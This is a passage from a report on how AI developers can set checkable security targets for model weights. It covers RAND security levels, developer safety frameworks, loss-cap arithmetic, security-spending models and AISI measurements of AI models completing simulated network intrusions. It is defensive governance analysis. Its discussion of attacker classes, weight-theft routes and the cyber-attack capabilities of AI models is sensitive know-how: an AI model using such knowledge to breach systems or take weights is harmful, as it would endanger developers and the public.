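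In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because an isolated network can't serve customers over the internet. RAND recommended developing special hardware that would hold a model's weights and output only the model's answers. It expected a company to also need help from national security agencies.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly stricter security, some wanted it slightly looser, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. On SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about the whole approach. Some thought the SL3 controls were enough against every attacker, which would make spending on SL4 a waste. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, in which case SL5 would be unattainable however much a firm spent.

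The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a limit in the low tens, while others thought that was unnecessary or impractical. The invented firm has 50 accounts that can read its weights, which would probably be too many for the first group. As a compromise, RAND suggests letting more people work with the model through interfaces that don't allow them to copy the weights.

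Limits on output rate caused a heated debate. Supporters considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while opponents called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users. The one-terabyte example favours the supporters, but it concerns a text model. Researchers who copy the weights between data centres every day would find a limit of one megabyte a second unworkable.

The experts' estimates of feasibility varied in a similar way. Their ratings were close for attacks through software and passwords, and for less capable attackers generally, but varied much more for physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, bribery and extortion, and for attacks by states. They agreed that nobody knows much about attacks specific to AI, such as using a model's answers to copy it.

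An SL2 target therefore has a much firmer basis than an SL4 target. Two competent assessors will probably agree on what an SL2 system needs, but they may disagree about whether a system with every SL4 control could stop a foreign intelligence service. At the higher levels, experts agreed strongly on one measure, confidential computing, which many of them recommended independently. It keeps data encrypted in memory while the processor works on them. RAND considered the technology promising but not ready for production in mid-2024.

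### A strong defence does not offset a weak one

RAND warns that extra protection against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. The categories often provide separate routes to the weights, and a thief needs only one.

Suppose an attacker can try one route from each of RAND's nine categories. Eight of them succeed 1 percent of the time. The ninth, through a supplier with weak security, succeeds 50 percent of the time. If the routes are independent, the attacker's overall chance is:

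- 1 − (0.99⁸ × 0.50) = 54 percent

The firm can spend its budget on halving the risk on all eight strong routes, which lowers the overall chance to 52 percent, or on halving the risk on the weak route alone, which lowers it to 31 percent. The first option would score higher on a scorecard that counts improvements, because it improves eight of the nine categories.

The weakest category therefore determines the security level, as does the least protected copy of the weights. RAND also advises firms to complete one level before investing in the next, except for measures that take years to prepare.

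### From benchmarks to lists of controls

A firm could use RAND's 2024 benchmarks to plan, but RAND did not intend them as a complete standard or as a basis for compliance checks. A benchmark such as "an insider-threat programme" might mean anything from an annual talk to constant monitoring, so two assessors could disagree about whether a firm meets it.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, proposes a standard for SL3. It contains 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that are highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders. RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and designed them so that an organisation could introduce them gradually over six to 12 months.

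The invented firm can now replace "at least SL3" with a checkable target: "By 31 December, every system that stores or runs the weights meets every applicable control in RAND's 2026 SL3 standard." The firm should also specify who decides which controls apply, because managers could otherwise make it compliant by declaring the most expensive ones inapplicable.

The most detailed proposal for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of a US non-profit that works with AI companies, chip makers and security officials. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is its first version. It also builds on SP 800-53, but lists only 43 controls in ten families. That is fewer than for SL3, even though SL5 is much stricter, so the number of controls in a standard can't indicate how strict it is. The list is shorter because the first version concentrates on facilities, hardware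 and staff, which a developer has to plan years ahead if it wants to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The project aims to make SL5 available without requiring anyone to adopt it yet. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, US developers should be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. A firm could write this as a readiness target, such as "SL5 within six months of a decision by the board". It would have to build the facilities before the decision, because an isolated data centre takes more than six months to build. The task force expects that, on the current path, AI will reach the thresholds for automating AI research before developers reach SL5.

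NIST is preparing its own lists for AI, called control overlays, which select controls from SP 800-53 and adapt them to a particular use. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and asked for comments on a first outline by 13 February 2026. That outline, *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), covers organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. It assumes they already meet NIST's "moderate" baseline, a standard set of controls for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic damage.

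The overlays are voluntary, and NIST planned to write them one use case at a time. The first outline is of limited use to a firm that hosts a valuable language model. It also doesn't correspond to a RAND level, because NIST's baselines depend on how much damage a breach would do, while RAND's levels depend on who might attack. A firm could meet the moderate baseline without knowing which class of attacker it can stop. Still, RAND's SL3 standard and the SL5 standard take their controls from the same NIST catalogue, so a firm can keep a single list and mark which standard requires each control.

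### A separate level for algorithmic insights

A developer can reach a high security level for its model weights and still have the methods behind them stolen. In the 2026 study that lists 44 attacks on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. To show how valuable such a theft could be, they note that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

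The main principle at the higher levels is compartmentalisation, meaning each person and system holds only part of the knowledge. ISL3 adds formal data classification, separate network segments, supplier checks and a programme against insider threats. Technical controls aren't enough, because the experts rated attacks through people and poor procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

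A firm can choose different levels for its two assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it considers the weights the more likely target. Insight controls are of little use unless the weights are also secured to a suitable level, since someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods from them. Because the levels can differ, the invented firm should name the asset if it reports "SL4".

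### When a more capable model needs a higher level

A security level chosen for today's model may be too low for the next one, so several developers base the required level on what a model can do. They pair a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger, with a key control indicator, a measurable sign that the safeguards are strong enough.

Suppose the invented firm tests its model on 100 practice computer networks. The key risk indicator is the share of networks that the model breaks into without human help, and the firm sets the threshold at 50 percent. The key control indicator is the security level of the systems that hold the weights, with a threshold of SL3. If the model breaks into 50 or more networks, the firm must reach SL3 before it releases the model.

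Both the condition and the promised response need a number or a class that someone can check. "If the model is dangerous, we will apply strong security" has the right structure, but it lets the firm decide what counts as "dangerous" and "strong" after it has seen the results.

Timing is also a problem, because the weights exist before anyone can test the finished model, and SL3 may take a year to reach. A firm that waits for the test results before starting work on SL3 will either delay the release or leave a dangerous model under weaker protection. It can avoid this with a lower warning threshold, for example by starting the work when a model breaks into 30 networks.

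According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, prepared the measures in its ASL-3 standard although its best model at the time did not require them, because future models were increasingly likely to. It first applied them with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards, despite their similar names. In the same month, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, as well as insiders working for a state. Under the policy, sophisticated insiders included people with standing access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a developer could meet that version of ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

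Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the most direct link to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version defines critical capability levels and recommends a RAND level for each. It recommends SL2 for models that can seriously help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of a research team. SL2 seems low for a model that could help people build biological weapons, because crime syndicates and terrorist organisations belong to OC3.

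The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI describes the security controls in its own terms and doesn't name a RAND level. An assessor can check whether a listed control exists, but the framework doesn't state which class of attacker the controls together should withstand.

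The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, takes the opposite approach and starts with the attacker. Developers of the most capable models must define a "security goal" that specifies which attackers their measures should stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. This is close to OC3, but developers choose the exact goal themselves and must justify it by the model's current and expected capabilities. Models less capable than one already available for download are exempt, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

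METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, drew partly on the Code to write a template that developers can adapt. A developer compares the assessed risk with a set of tiers, then checks whether its safeguards are effective enough for that much risk. The template uses the same pair of indicators, but developers have to fill in the thresholds.

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examines how well developers do this. It scores twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

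The median score was 18 percent and the highest was 35 percent. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so developers could improve a good deal by copying one another but would still miss almost half of what SaferAI looks for.

Scores were especially low on the parts that matter most for measurable targets. Every framework scored below 25 percent on risk tolerance, which is how much harm a developer will accept and with what probability. Only two scored above zero for quantitative containment thresholds, which state numerically how reliably security must keep a model from unauthorised people. "SL3" would not qualify, because it is a class rather than a number. A quantitative threshold might require that criminals or insiders have at most a 1 percent chance per year of obtaining the weights.

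These results measure documents and not security, so a developer with a vague framework would score badly however good its defences were. SaferAI also favours numerical risk management, so a low score partly reflects a disagreement about method. A developer could reasonably answer that nobody can verify a limit of 1 percent a year on an event this rare, whereas an assessor can check 262 controls one by one. That is a good defence of using a security level as the containment threshold, but it doesn't excuse the low scores on risk tolerance, because a developer that won't state how much risk it accepts can't explain why it chose SL3 over SL4.

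At least one of the twelve frameworks has since changed substantially. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the new version has a table of the safeguards Anthropic thinks are necessary at each capability threshold. The company lists its own plans separately because, it says, the total risk depends on every developer, so one company can't reduce it to an acceptable level alone.

According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version of the policy requires Anthropic's own security to protect against insiders. The policy recommends more for the industry, namely RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive. An assessor who reads "SL4" in the policy therefore has to check whether it is advice to the industry or a target for Anthropic itself.

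### Where the developers stand

There is little public evidence of which security levels developers actually reach. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes one failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The flaw remained open for several weeks until an outsider reported it in April, and Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

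Nobody took any weights, so this incident would not count as a loss under a target that covers only weight theft. It is still relevant to the company's security level. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires suppliers' security to match the organisation's own, and people at suppliers obtained access they shouldn't have had. Anthropic also learned of the problem from outside, which suggests that its monitoring missed several weeks of unauthorised use. One incident can't establish a level, but it points to a category that an assessor should examine closely.

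The most direct claim came from the *Financial Times*, which reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report and received no immediate comment from either company, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

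ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) includes replies from both companies. Anthropic said that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security that requires cooperation with government. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. In the replies as ProtoThema reports them, neither company confirms or disputes the rating.

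The rating is plausible, but the accounts omit most of what the invented firm would need to accept it as evidence. Neither specifies who carried out the assessments, when, on which systems, or whether the assessors used RAND's 2024 benchmark or its 262 controls from 2026. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, also overstates the finding by summarising it as a rating below the "required" SL3. The original wording is consistent with one or both companies being at SL3, and RAND doesn't require any company to reach that level.

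RAND's scale has no level between SL2 and SL3, so a system that misses part of SL3 is at SL2 at best. A company described as "slightly below SL3" might lack three minor controls, or it might have no effective protection against insiders. A list of the missing controls would show which is true.

A system at SL3 should stop criminals and insiders, but by definition RAND doesn't expect it to stop the standard operations of leading states. The headlines about Chinese hackers are therefore less newsworthy than they seem, since they would still be accurate if both companies fully reached SL3. If SL4 is the right level for the most capable models, as Anthropic itself recommends for the industry, then two of the leading developers are at least one level short of it.

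## Combining a loss cap with mandatory controls

A firm can adopt a loss cap and an MFA requirement at the same time, and the requirement lowers the loss that the cap limits. Suppose the invented firm made its estimate of $3.6 million a year before it required MFA. If MFA stops 90 percent of the credential thefts that would have succeeded, the new estimate is:

- Stolen credentials: 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 thefts a year
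- Other routes: 0.03 thefts a year, as before
- Loss event frequency: 0.015 + 0.03 = 0.045 thefts a year
- Expected annual loss: 0.045 × $20 million = $0.9 million

The 90 percent figure is an assumption. If MFA stops only half of these thefts, the expected loss more than doubles.

| Share of credential thefts that MFA stops | Thefts a year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.18 | $3.6 million |
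| 50% | 0.105 | $2.1 million |
| 76% | 0.066 | $1.3 million |
| 90% | 0.045 | $0.9 million |
| 99% | 0.032 | $0.6 million |

The 76 percent is Google's figure for targeted attacks, and Microsoft's researchers measured nearly 99 percent for accounts with leaked passwords. Raising MFA's effectiveness above 90 percent saves the firm little, because thefts through other routes would still cost it $0.6 million a year.

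The stricter version of the cap, which fixes sigma at 2.0, allows at most 0.135 thefts a year. The firm would meet that limit if MFA stopped at least 30 percent of credential thefts. Analysts who disagree about whether MFA stops 50 or 90 percent can therefore still agree that the firm would pass.

The firm could easily overestimate the benefit, though. If its 6 percent susceptibility came from a test of logins that already required MFA, it would count MFA's protection twice. Criminals may also switch to other routes. If they made 2.5 extra attempts a year through those routes, with the usual 2 percent chance of success, the firm could expect 0.05 more thefts a year, and its expected loss would be $1.9 million instead of $0.9 million.

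### Representing a control in FAIR-CAM

The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model* (2025), or FAIR-CAM, is a companion to FAIR that describes how controls change the frequency or size of losses. It has three groups of controls:

- **Loss event controls** affect losses directly, as a login system does.
- **Variance management controls** keep other controls working. Audits are an example.
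- **Decision support controls** improve decisions about the other controls, for example through risk analysis.

In the FAIR equations, preventive controls lower contact frequency through avoidance, the probability of action through deterrence, and susceptibility through resistance. FAIR-CAM classifies authentication as a resistance control and measures it as the probability of resisting a harmful action. In the firm's estimate, MFA that stops 90 percent of credential thefts lowers susceptibility on that route from 6 percent to 0.6 percent.

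The FAIR Institute judges any control by its capability, coverage and reliability. Suppose MFA stops 98 percent of attempted thefts when it is required and working properly, 95 percent of attempts are against accounts that require it, and it works properly 97 percent of the time. If these factors are independent, MFA stops 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 90 percent, of all attempts.

Coverage here means the share of attacks aimed at accounts that require MFA, not the share of accounts that require it. If criminals look for accounts without MFA and 47 percent of their attacks reach one, coverage drops to 53 percent and the overall effect to 50 percent. That could happen even if 49 of the firm's 50 sensitive accounts required MFA.

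Reliability depends on how often a control fails and how long each failure lasts. Suppose a faulty update switches off MFA twice a year, and the firm needs two days to fix it once someone notices. With a weekly check, each failure lasts five or six days on average, which gives the 97 percent reliability above. With a quarterly check, each failure lasts about 47 days on average, so reliability drops to 74 percent and the expected annual loss rises from $0.9 million to about $1.5 million. Checking weekly instead of quarterly therefore reduces the firm's expected loss by about $0.6 million a year.

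FAIR-CAM also distinguishes controls that can work alone from those that need each other. Any one of avoidance, deterrence and resistance can prevent a theft. Detection requires a record of the activity, a person or program to review it, and the ability to recognise a theft. If the firm logs 90 percent of large file transfers and its software would recognise 80 percent of thefts in those logs, it can detect at most 72 percent of thefts made through such transfers.

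The review also has to happen before the copying finishes. If a limit on output rate makes copying the weights take 11 days, a daily review leaves plenty of time to intervene, but a monthly review would fall within those 11 days only about one time in three.

These units make it easier to argue about a control's effect, but the firm still has to find the values. It can get coverage and reliability from its own records, while it needs attack tests or outside studies to estimate capability.

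### How much to spend

Suppose hardware keys, spare keys and support cost the firm $300,000 a year. Credential thefts cost it $3 million a year without MFA, so MFA pays for itself if it stops at least 10 percent of them. Even the pessimistic estimate is that it stops 50 percent.

For security spending in general, Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, derived a limit that security managers often cite. Their model uses four quantities:

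- L is the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss if it succeeds.
- v is the chance that an attack succeeds without new spending, so vL is the expected loss.
- z is the amount of new spending.
- S(z, v) is the chance that an attack succeeds after that spending.

The net benefit of spending is (v − S(z, v)) × L − z. It is greatest when one more dollar of spending lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

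To find that point, one has to know how S declines as z grows. Gordon and Loeb studied two classes of function, in which α and β describe how productive the spending is:

- S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β, where α is above zero and β is at least 1
- S = v^(αz + 1), where α is above zero

For both classes, the best amount to spend never exceeds vL ÷ e, or about 37 percent of the expected loss. With an expected loss of $3.6 million, the firm should spend at most $1.3 million.

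The best amount to spend is often much lower than 37 percent of the expected loss. In the first class with β = 1, it never exceeds 25 percent. For the firm, that would be $0.9 million, which would halve the expected loss to $1.8 million. Each dollar beyond that would save less than a dollar. So a manager who treats 37 percent as a standard budget will usually overspend, if the model fits.

The Gordon-Loeb model makes strong assumptions. The firm cares only about average outcomes and faces a single threat whose frequency it can't influence. It already has some security, so new spending has no fixed costs, and each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) replaces the original model's fixed conditions with attacks that come in bursts.

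The assumption of diminishing returns is doubtful for MFA. If there are 50 accounts and criminals always find any account without MFA, protecting the first 49 brings no benefit until the fiftieth is protected too. A manager who assumed that the first few accounts bring most of the benefit would stop too early.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37 percent is the limit for every function that meets their conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson showed that it isn't by constructing functions that meet the conditions but for which the best amount approaches 50 percent. In such a case, the firm might spend almost $1.8 million to cut its expected loss to about $0.9 million.

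Without one technical condition on smoothness, the best amount to spend on security can approach 100 percent of the expected loss. Suppose the risk falls in almost a straight line as spending rises, reaching zero at $3.5 million. Each dollar then saves about $1.03 in expected losses, so the firm should spend nearly the whole $3.5 million.

Hausken had found earlier counterexamples, but Willemson notes that they departed further from the original model. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov have since extended the 37 percent rule to many more functions, so it can still be useful. Because of the counterexamples, however, a firm has to know roughly how its risk responds to spending before it can rely on the rule. Willemson sees no reason to assume that either of the two original classes describes any real system.

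A more practical difficulty is that attackers respond to the defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models a rational attacker who also decides how much to invest. The defender's best spending is then often higher than in the Gordon-Loeb model, and can reach the full potential loss from a breach. For a gang that wants one particular AI model, this is a closer description than a fixed probability of attack.

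The 37 percent limit is also only as accurate as the estimate of expected loss. With sigma at 2.0, the firm's expected loss is $6.7 million and the limit rises to $2.5 million. For a single control like MFA, comparing its cost and savings directly is more reliable, because the comparison doesn't depend on the shape of an unknown function.

### The case for a mandatory floor

A mandatory floor is a set of controls that a firm must have no matter how low its estimated loss is. It can be a single rule, such as the MFA requirement, or a whole list, such as RAND's SL3 standard.

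Without a floor, the firm's managers could decline to introduce MFA because $3.6 million is already below the $5 million cap, even though MFA would save several times what it costs. A cap on the total also lets a firm offset a weak login with better protection elsewhere in its loss estimate, but RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't close a gap in protection against another.

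Economic models can recommend neglecting the weakest systems. In the second Gordon-Loeb class, protecting a very vulnerable system is so expensive that the best amount to spend is zero. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with L at $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the vulnerability is between about 10 and 70 percent. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) reproduces this pattern. Spending nothing may be sensible for a secret that is bound to leak anyway, but an analyst could use the same reasoning to leave a server full of model weights unprotected because it is so vulnerable.

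The main reason for a floor is that the estimate may be wrong. Suppose the susceptibility for stolen credentials is 13 percent, the top of the experts' range, rather than the estimated 6 percent. Without MFA, the expected annual loss is then $7.1 million, and the firm has been over its cap without knowing it. With MFA, the loss is about $1.3 million if MFA stops 90 percent of these thefts and $3.9 million if it stops half. The floor keeps the firm below its cap in both cases.

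A floor can also protect people outside the firm. In the earlier example, thefts caused outsiders $9 million a year of harm that the firm didn't pay for. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the Gordon-Loeb model that adds such costs to the firm's own. The combined loss is $12.6 million, so the 37 percent rule gives a limit of $4.6 million, more than the firm's own expected loss. A manager who considered only the firm's interests wouldn't approve that much, so someone else has to require the extra protection if society wants it.

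Compliance with a mandatory control is easy to check. For example, an assessor can test in a few minutes whether an account accepts a password alone.

### The case against fixed rules

Security rules go out of date quickly. A firm that wrote "all staff must use MFA" when text-message codes were the usual method could still comply by using those codes today, although criminals know how to phish them. A rule can also be too specific, such as one that names a product and prevents the firm from switching to a better one.

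Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare rules with principles for regulating the most capable AI systems. They warn that specific rules can encourage a box-ticking attitude or even attempts to exploit loopholes. Their example is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly during official tests and polluted far more on the road. But Volkswagen was evading a numerical limit on emissions, so the example counts just as much against loss caps, which a firm can game by choosing favourable inputs to its loss estimate.

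*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) offers some evidence on the gap between compliance and security. Five researchers went through three AI governance frameworks line by line and identified 136 security concerns, and four industry experts reviewed the findings. By the researchers' count, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves 69 percent of the risks they identified unaddressed, and a UK data protection toolkit leaves 80 percent of the high-risk ones unresolved.

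These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers assessed documents and didn't compare breaches at firms that follow them. Their scores also treat ranks for likelihood and severity as ordinary numbers, and two of the frameworks were never meant to be security standards, as the study acknowledges. The study's diagnosis is more useful. It identifies under-defined processes and too little guidance on implementation as the main causes, and calls for more specific, enforceable controls. It therefore shows the danger of complying with a vague document and, if anything, supports precise rules.

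The most serious objection is that a rule can divert money from larger risks. Once MFA stops 90 percent of credential thefts, the rest cost the firm $300,000 a year, while thefts by its own staff cost it $3 million. If a new rule forced the firm to spend $400,000 on a further login control, it would lose money even if the control worked perfectly. The same amount might buy an insider-threat programme that prevents a fifth of insider thefts and saves $600,000 a year. A floor should therefore contain only controls that are worth having under almost any plausible loss estimate, and the firm should use its own estimate to decide on other controls.

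### How specific a rule should be

Regulators have long debated the same choice. A prescriptive rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, specifies the required behaviour, while a principle such as "drive at a reasonable speed" lets the driver decide how to comply. Schuett and colleagues note that writers also call the second approach performance-based or outcome-based regulation, though some scholars distinguish between these terms.

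A loss cap leaves the choice of controls to the firm, as a principle would, but sets a threshold as precise as a speed limit. Verifying compliance still takes a lot of work, because an assessor has to judge the estimates behind the firm's expected-loss figure.

According to Schuett and colleagues, US nuclear regulators first imposed detailed requirements to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptable. Accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island showed that these requirements couldn't prevent serious failures, and many people also considered them too burdensome, so regulators began moving towards principles in the 1990s. The comparison with AI is limited because nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry did, while most AI expertise is inside the companies.

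Schuett and colleagues recommend the opposite sequence for AI. They think regulators should mostly start with principles and close oversight, and write more specific rules as they learn what works. But they treat security as a partial exception and place requirements for protecting model weights "somewhere in the middle of the spectrum" between principles and rules. This is because attacks specific to AI are poorly understood and much depends on how a firm implements its controls, but national security experts already know a lot about protecting secrets, and experts have written fairly prescriptive guidelines.

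To decide how specific a requirement should be, Schuett and colleagues ask how well people understand the risk, whether they know which behaviour reduces it, how important legal certainty is, and how far firms' incentives match the goal. By these criteria, MFA suits a specific rule, because criminals have stolen passwords for decades and phishing-resistant logins are a known remedy. Nobody yet knows which defence stops the theft of a model's abilities through its answers, so for that risk a firm would do better to set a goal and document how it tries to meet it.

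The same framework suggests a way to keep rules from going out of date so quickly. Laws are usually more abstract than regulations, and regulations more abstract than technical standards, which are easier to update. The invented firm can copy this structure by having its board require "phishing-resistant MFA for everyone who can reach the weights" and its security team update a technical annex of permitted devices every year.

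### When the targets disagree

The firm should pass only if it meets both the loss cap and the mandatory controls. If a low loss estimate could excuse a missing control, the controls would no longer protect the firm against a wrong estimate. The firm also shouldn't be able to use MFA to excuse an expected loss above the cap, because it could then pass while ignoring attackers who don't need a password.

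Suppose the cap covers all attackers. If MFA has no effect on losses to staff or foreign intelligence services, then with MFA at 90 percent the firm expects to lose $0.9 million a year to criminals, $3 million to its own staff and $4 million to foreign intelligence services, a total of $7.9 million. Even a perfect login would save only another $0.3 million, so the firm has to bring the total below $5 million another way, such as by cutting the number of people who can copy the weights.

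If managers think a required control is useless, they should use a scheduled review to propose changing the rule for everyone, because an exception they grant themselves after a failed check is much harder to distinguish from an excuse.

In the table, the first two examples apply the $5 million cap to criminals only, and the other two apply it to all attackers.

| Result | Example | Interpretation | What the firm should do |
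|---|---|---|---|
| Both met | MFA, $0.9 million | The firm passes, but thefts could increase fivefold before it exceeded the cap | Keep the control, repeat the estimate after each model release, and consider a lower cap |
| Only the cap met | No MFA, $3.6 million | The firm fails, and its low estimate may be wrong | Suspend access for accounts without MFA until they have it |
| Only the control met | MFA, $7.9 million | The firm fails, and most of the risk comes from attackers whom MFA doesn't stop | Reduce the largest remaining losses, or have the board justify a higher cap in writing |
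| Neither met | No MFA, $10.6 million | The firm fails on both counts | Introduce MFA first, because it is cheap and saves about $2.7 million a year, then repeat the estimate before choosing further controls |

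## Checking whether the thresholds are met

The invented firm now has a loss cap, an MFA requirement and a security level, each with a threshold. The available evidence on whether the firm meets them is much better for some targets than for others.

### The evidence for each target

The MFA requirement is the easiest to check because the login system stores each account's MFA setting. An assessor exports the settings, compares them with the list of accounts that can reach the weights, and searches the access logs for logins that didn't use MFA. The check has to cover every account, because if 50 accounts can read the weights and one lacks MFA, an assessor who samples ten has an 80 percent chance of missing it. An intruder with administrator rights can delete the log entries that record the intrusion, so the logs also need protection, such as a copy on a system that the firm's administrators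 can't change.

For a security level, the assessor can go through the list of controls, but only attack tests show whether the controls work together. In a penetration test, specialists look for weaknesses in a defined system over a set period. A red team imitates a particular class of attacker and pursues a goal, such as copying the weights, by any permitted route, often without warning the staff who should detect it. If a red team with a criminal gang's resources gets the weights, the firm can't stop OC3 attackers, however complete its list of controls. If the team fails, the firm learns only that this team couldn't get them with the time and budget it had.

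An assessor checking the loss cap can inspect only the arithmetic and the sources of the inputs. The most useful evidence is a record comparing the same analysts' past forecasts with what happened, so a firm without such a record should start one well before it needs it.

### Why a clean record proves little

Managers may prefer the simpler argument that nobody has ever stolen the firm's weights. The strength of this evidence depends on how many years it covers.

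If thefts happen independently at a steady average rate of λ a year, the chance of no theft in n years is e^(−λn). The usual way to get an upper bound is to find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

- e^(−λn) = 0.05
- λn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996
- λ = about 3 ÷ n

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly frequency. After five years without a theft, it is 0.6 thefts a year. At $20 million per theft, that would be an expected loss of $12 million a year, more than twice the firm's cap.

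| Yearly rate to rule out | Where the rate comes from | Clean years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | The $5 million cap, at $20 million per theft | 12 |
| 0.18 | The firm's estimate before MFA | 17 |
| 0.135 | The limit with sigma fixed at 2.0 | 22 |
| 0.045 | The estimate if MFA stops 90 percent of credential thefts | 67 |

A clean record is still some evidence that the theft rate is low. The chance of five years without a theft is 80 percent if the rate is 0.045 thefts a year and 41 percent if it is 0.18. A board that initially thought these two rates equally likely should, after five such years, give the lower one about a two-thirds chance.

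A single theft wouldn't show that the estimate was too low either, because at 0.18 thefts a year the firm has a 59 percent chance of at least one in five years. By the same 5 percent standard, it would take four thefts in five years to show that, and by then the problem would be obvious without a statistical test.

All of this assumes that the firm notices every theft. If it would detect only half of them, five years without a detected theft give an upper bound of 1.2 thefts a year, and ruling out a rate of 0.18 a year would take 33 years without a detected theft. If the firm doesn't know what share it would detect, a record of no detected thefts gives no upper bound. Outsiders sometimes notice a compromise before the victim does. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, a warning service run by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre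 (NCSC) alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises in the year to August 2026. Some of the suspicions may have been wrong, and some of the organisations may already have known, but the service would have little purpose if victims always noticed by themselves.

Developers could shorten the wait by pooling their records. Ten similar firms that have each gone two years without a theft have 20 theft-free years in total, which gives an upper bound of 0.15 thefts per firm per year. The calculation works only if the firms face about the same risk and all of them would report a theft. It also fails if they share a supplier, because one break-in there could expose several of them at once.

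### Attackers can change within months

The bound also assumes that the rate stays constant for the whole period. A record of 17 years without an incident reflects the average attacker over that time, so it is of little use to the firm if attackers have become much more capable in the last year.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has measured how fast this can happen. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. One imitates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged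 16.

In May, AISI reported that a later version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10 attempts.

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence by itself, since two equally capable models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. AISI's longer series of tests is more convincing. It measures how long a task, in human working time, the best models can complete with 80 percent reliability. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The two newest models then beat even that faster trend. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0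 months if any single earlier model is left out.

These measurements have limits. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the newest models succeeded at nearly all of them, so AISI couldn't tell how much further the models' abilities extend. The ranges also had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate above 78 percent with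 95 percent confidence, a much firmer result than 3 in 10.

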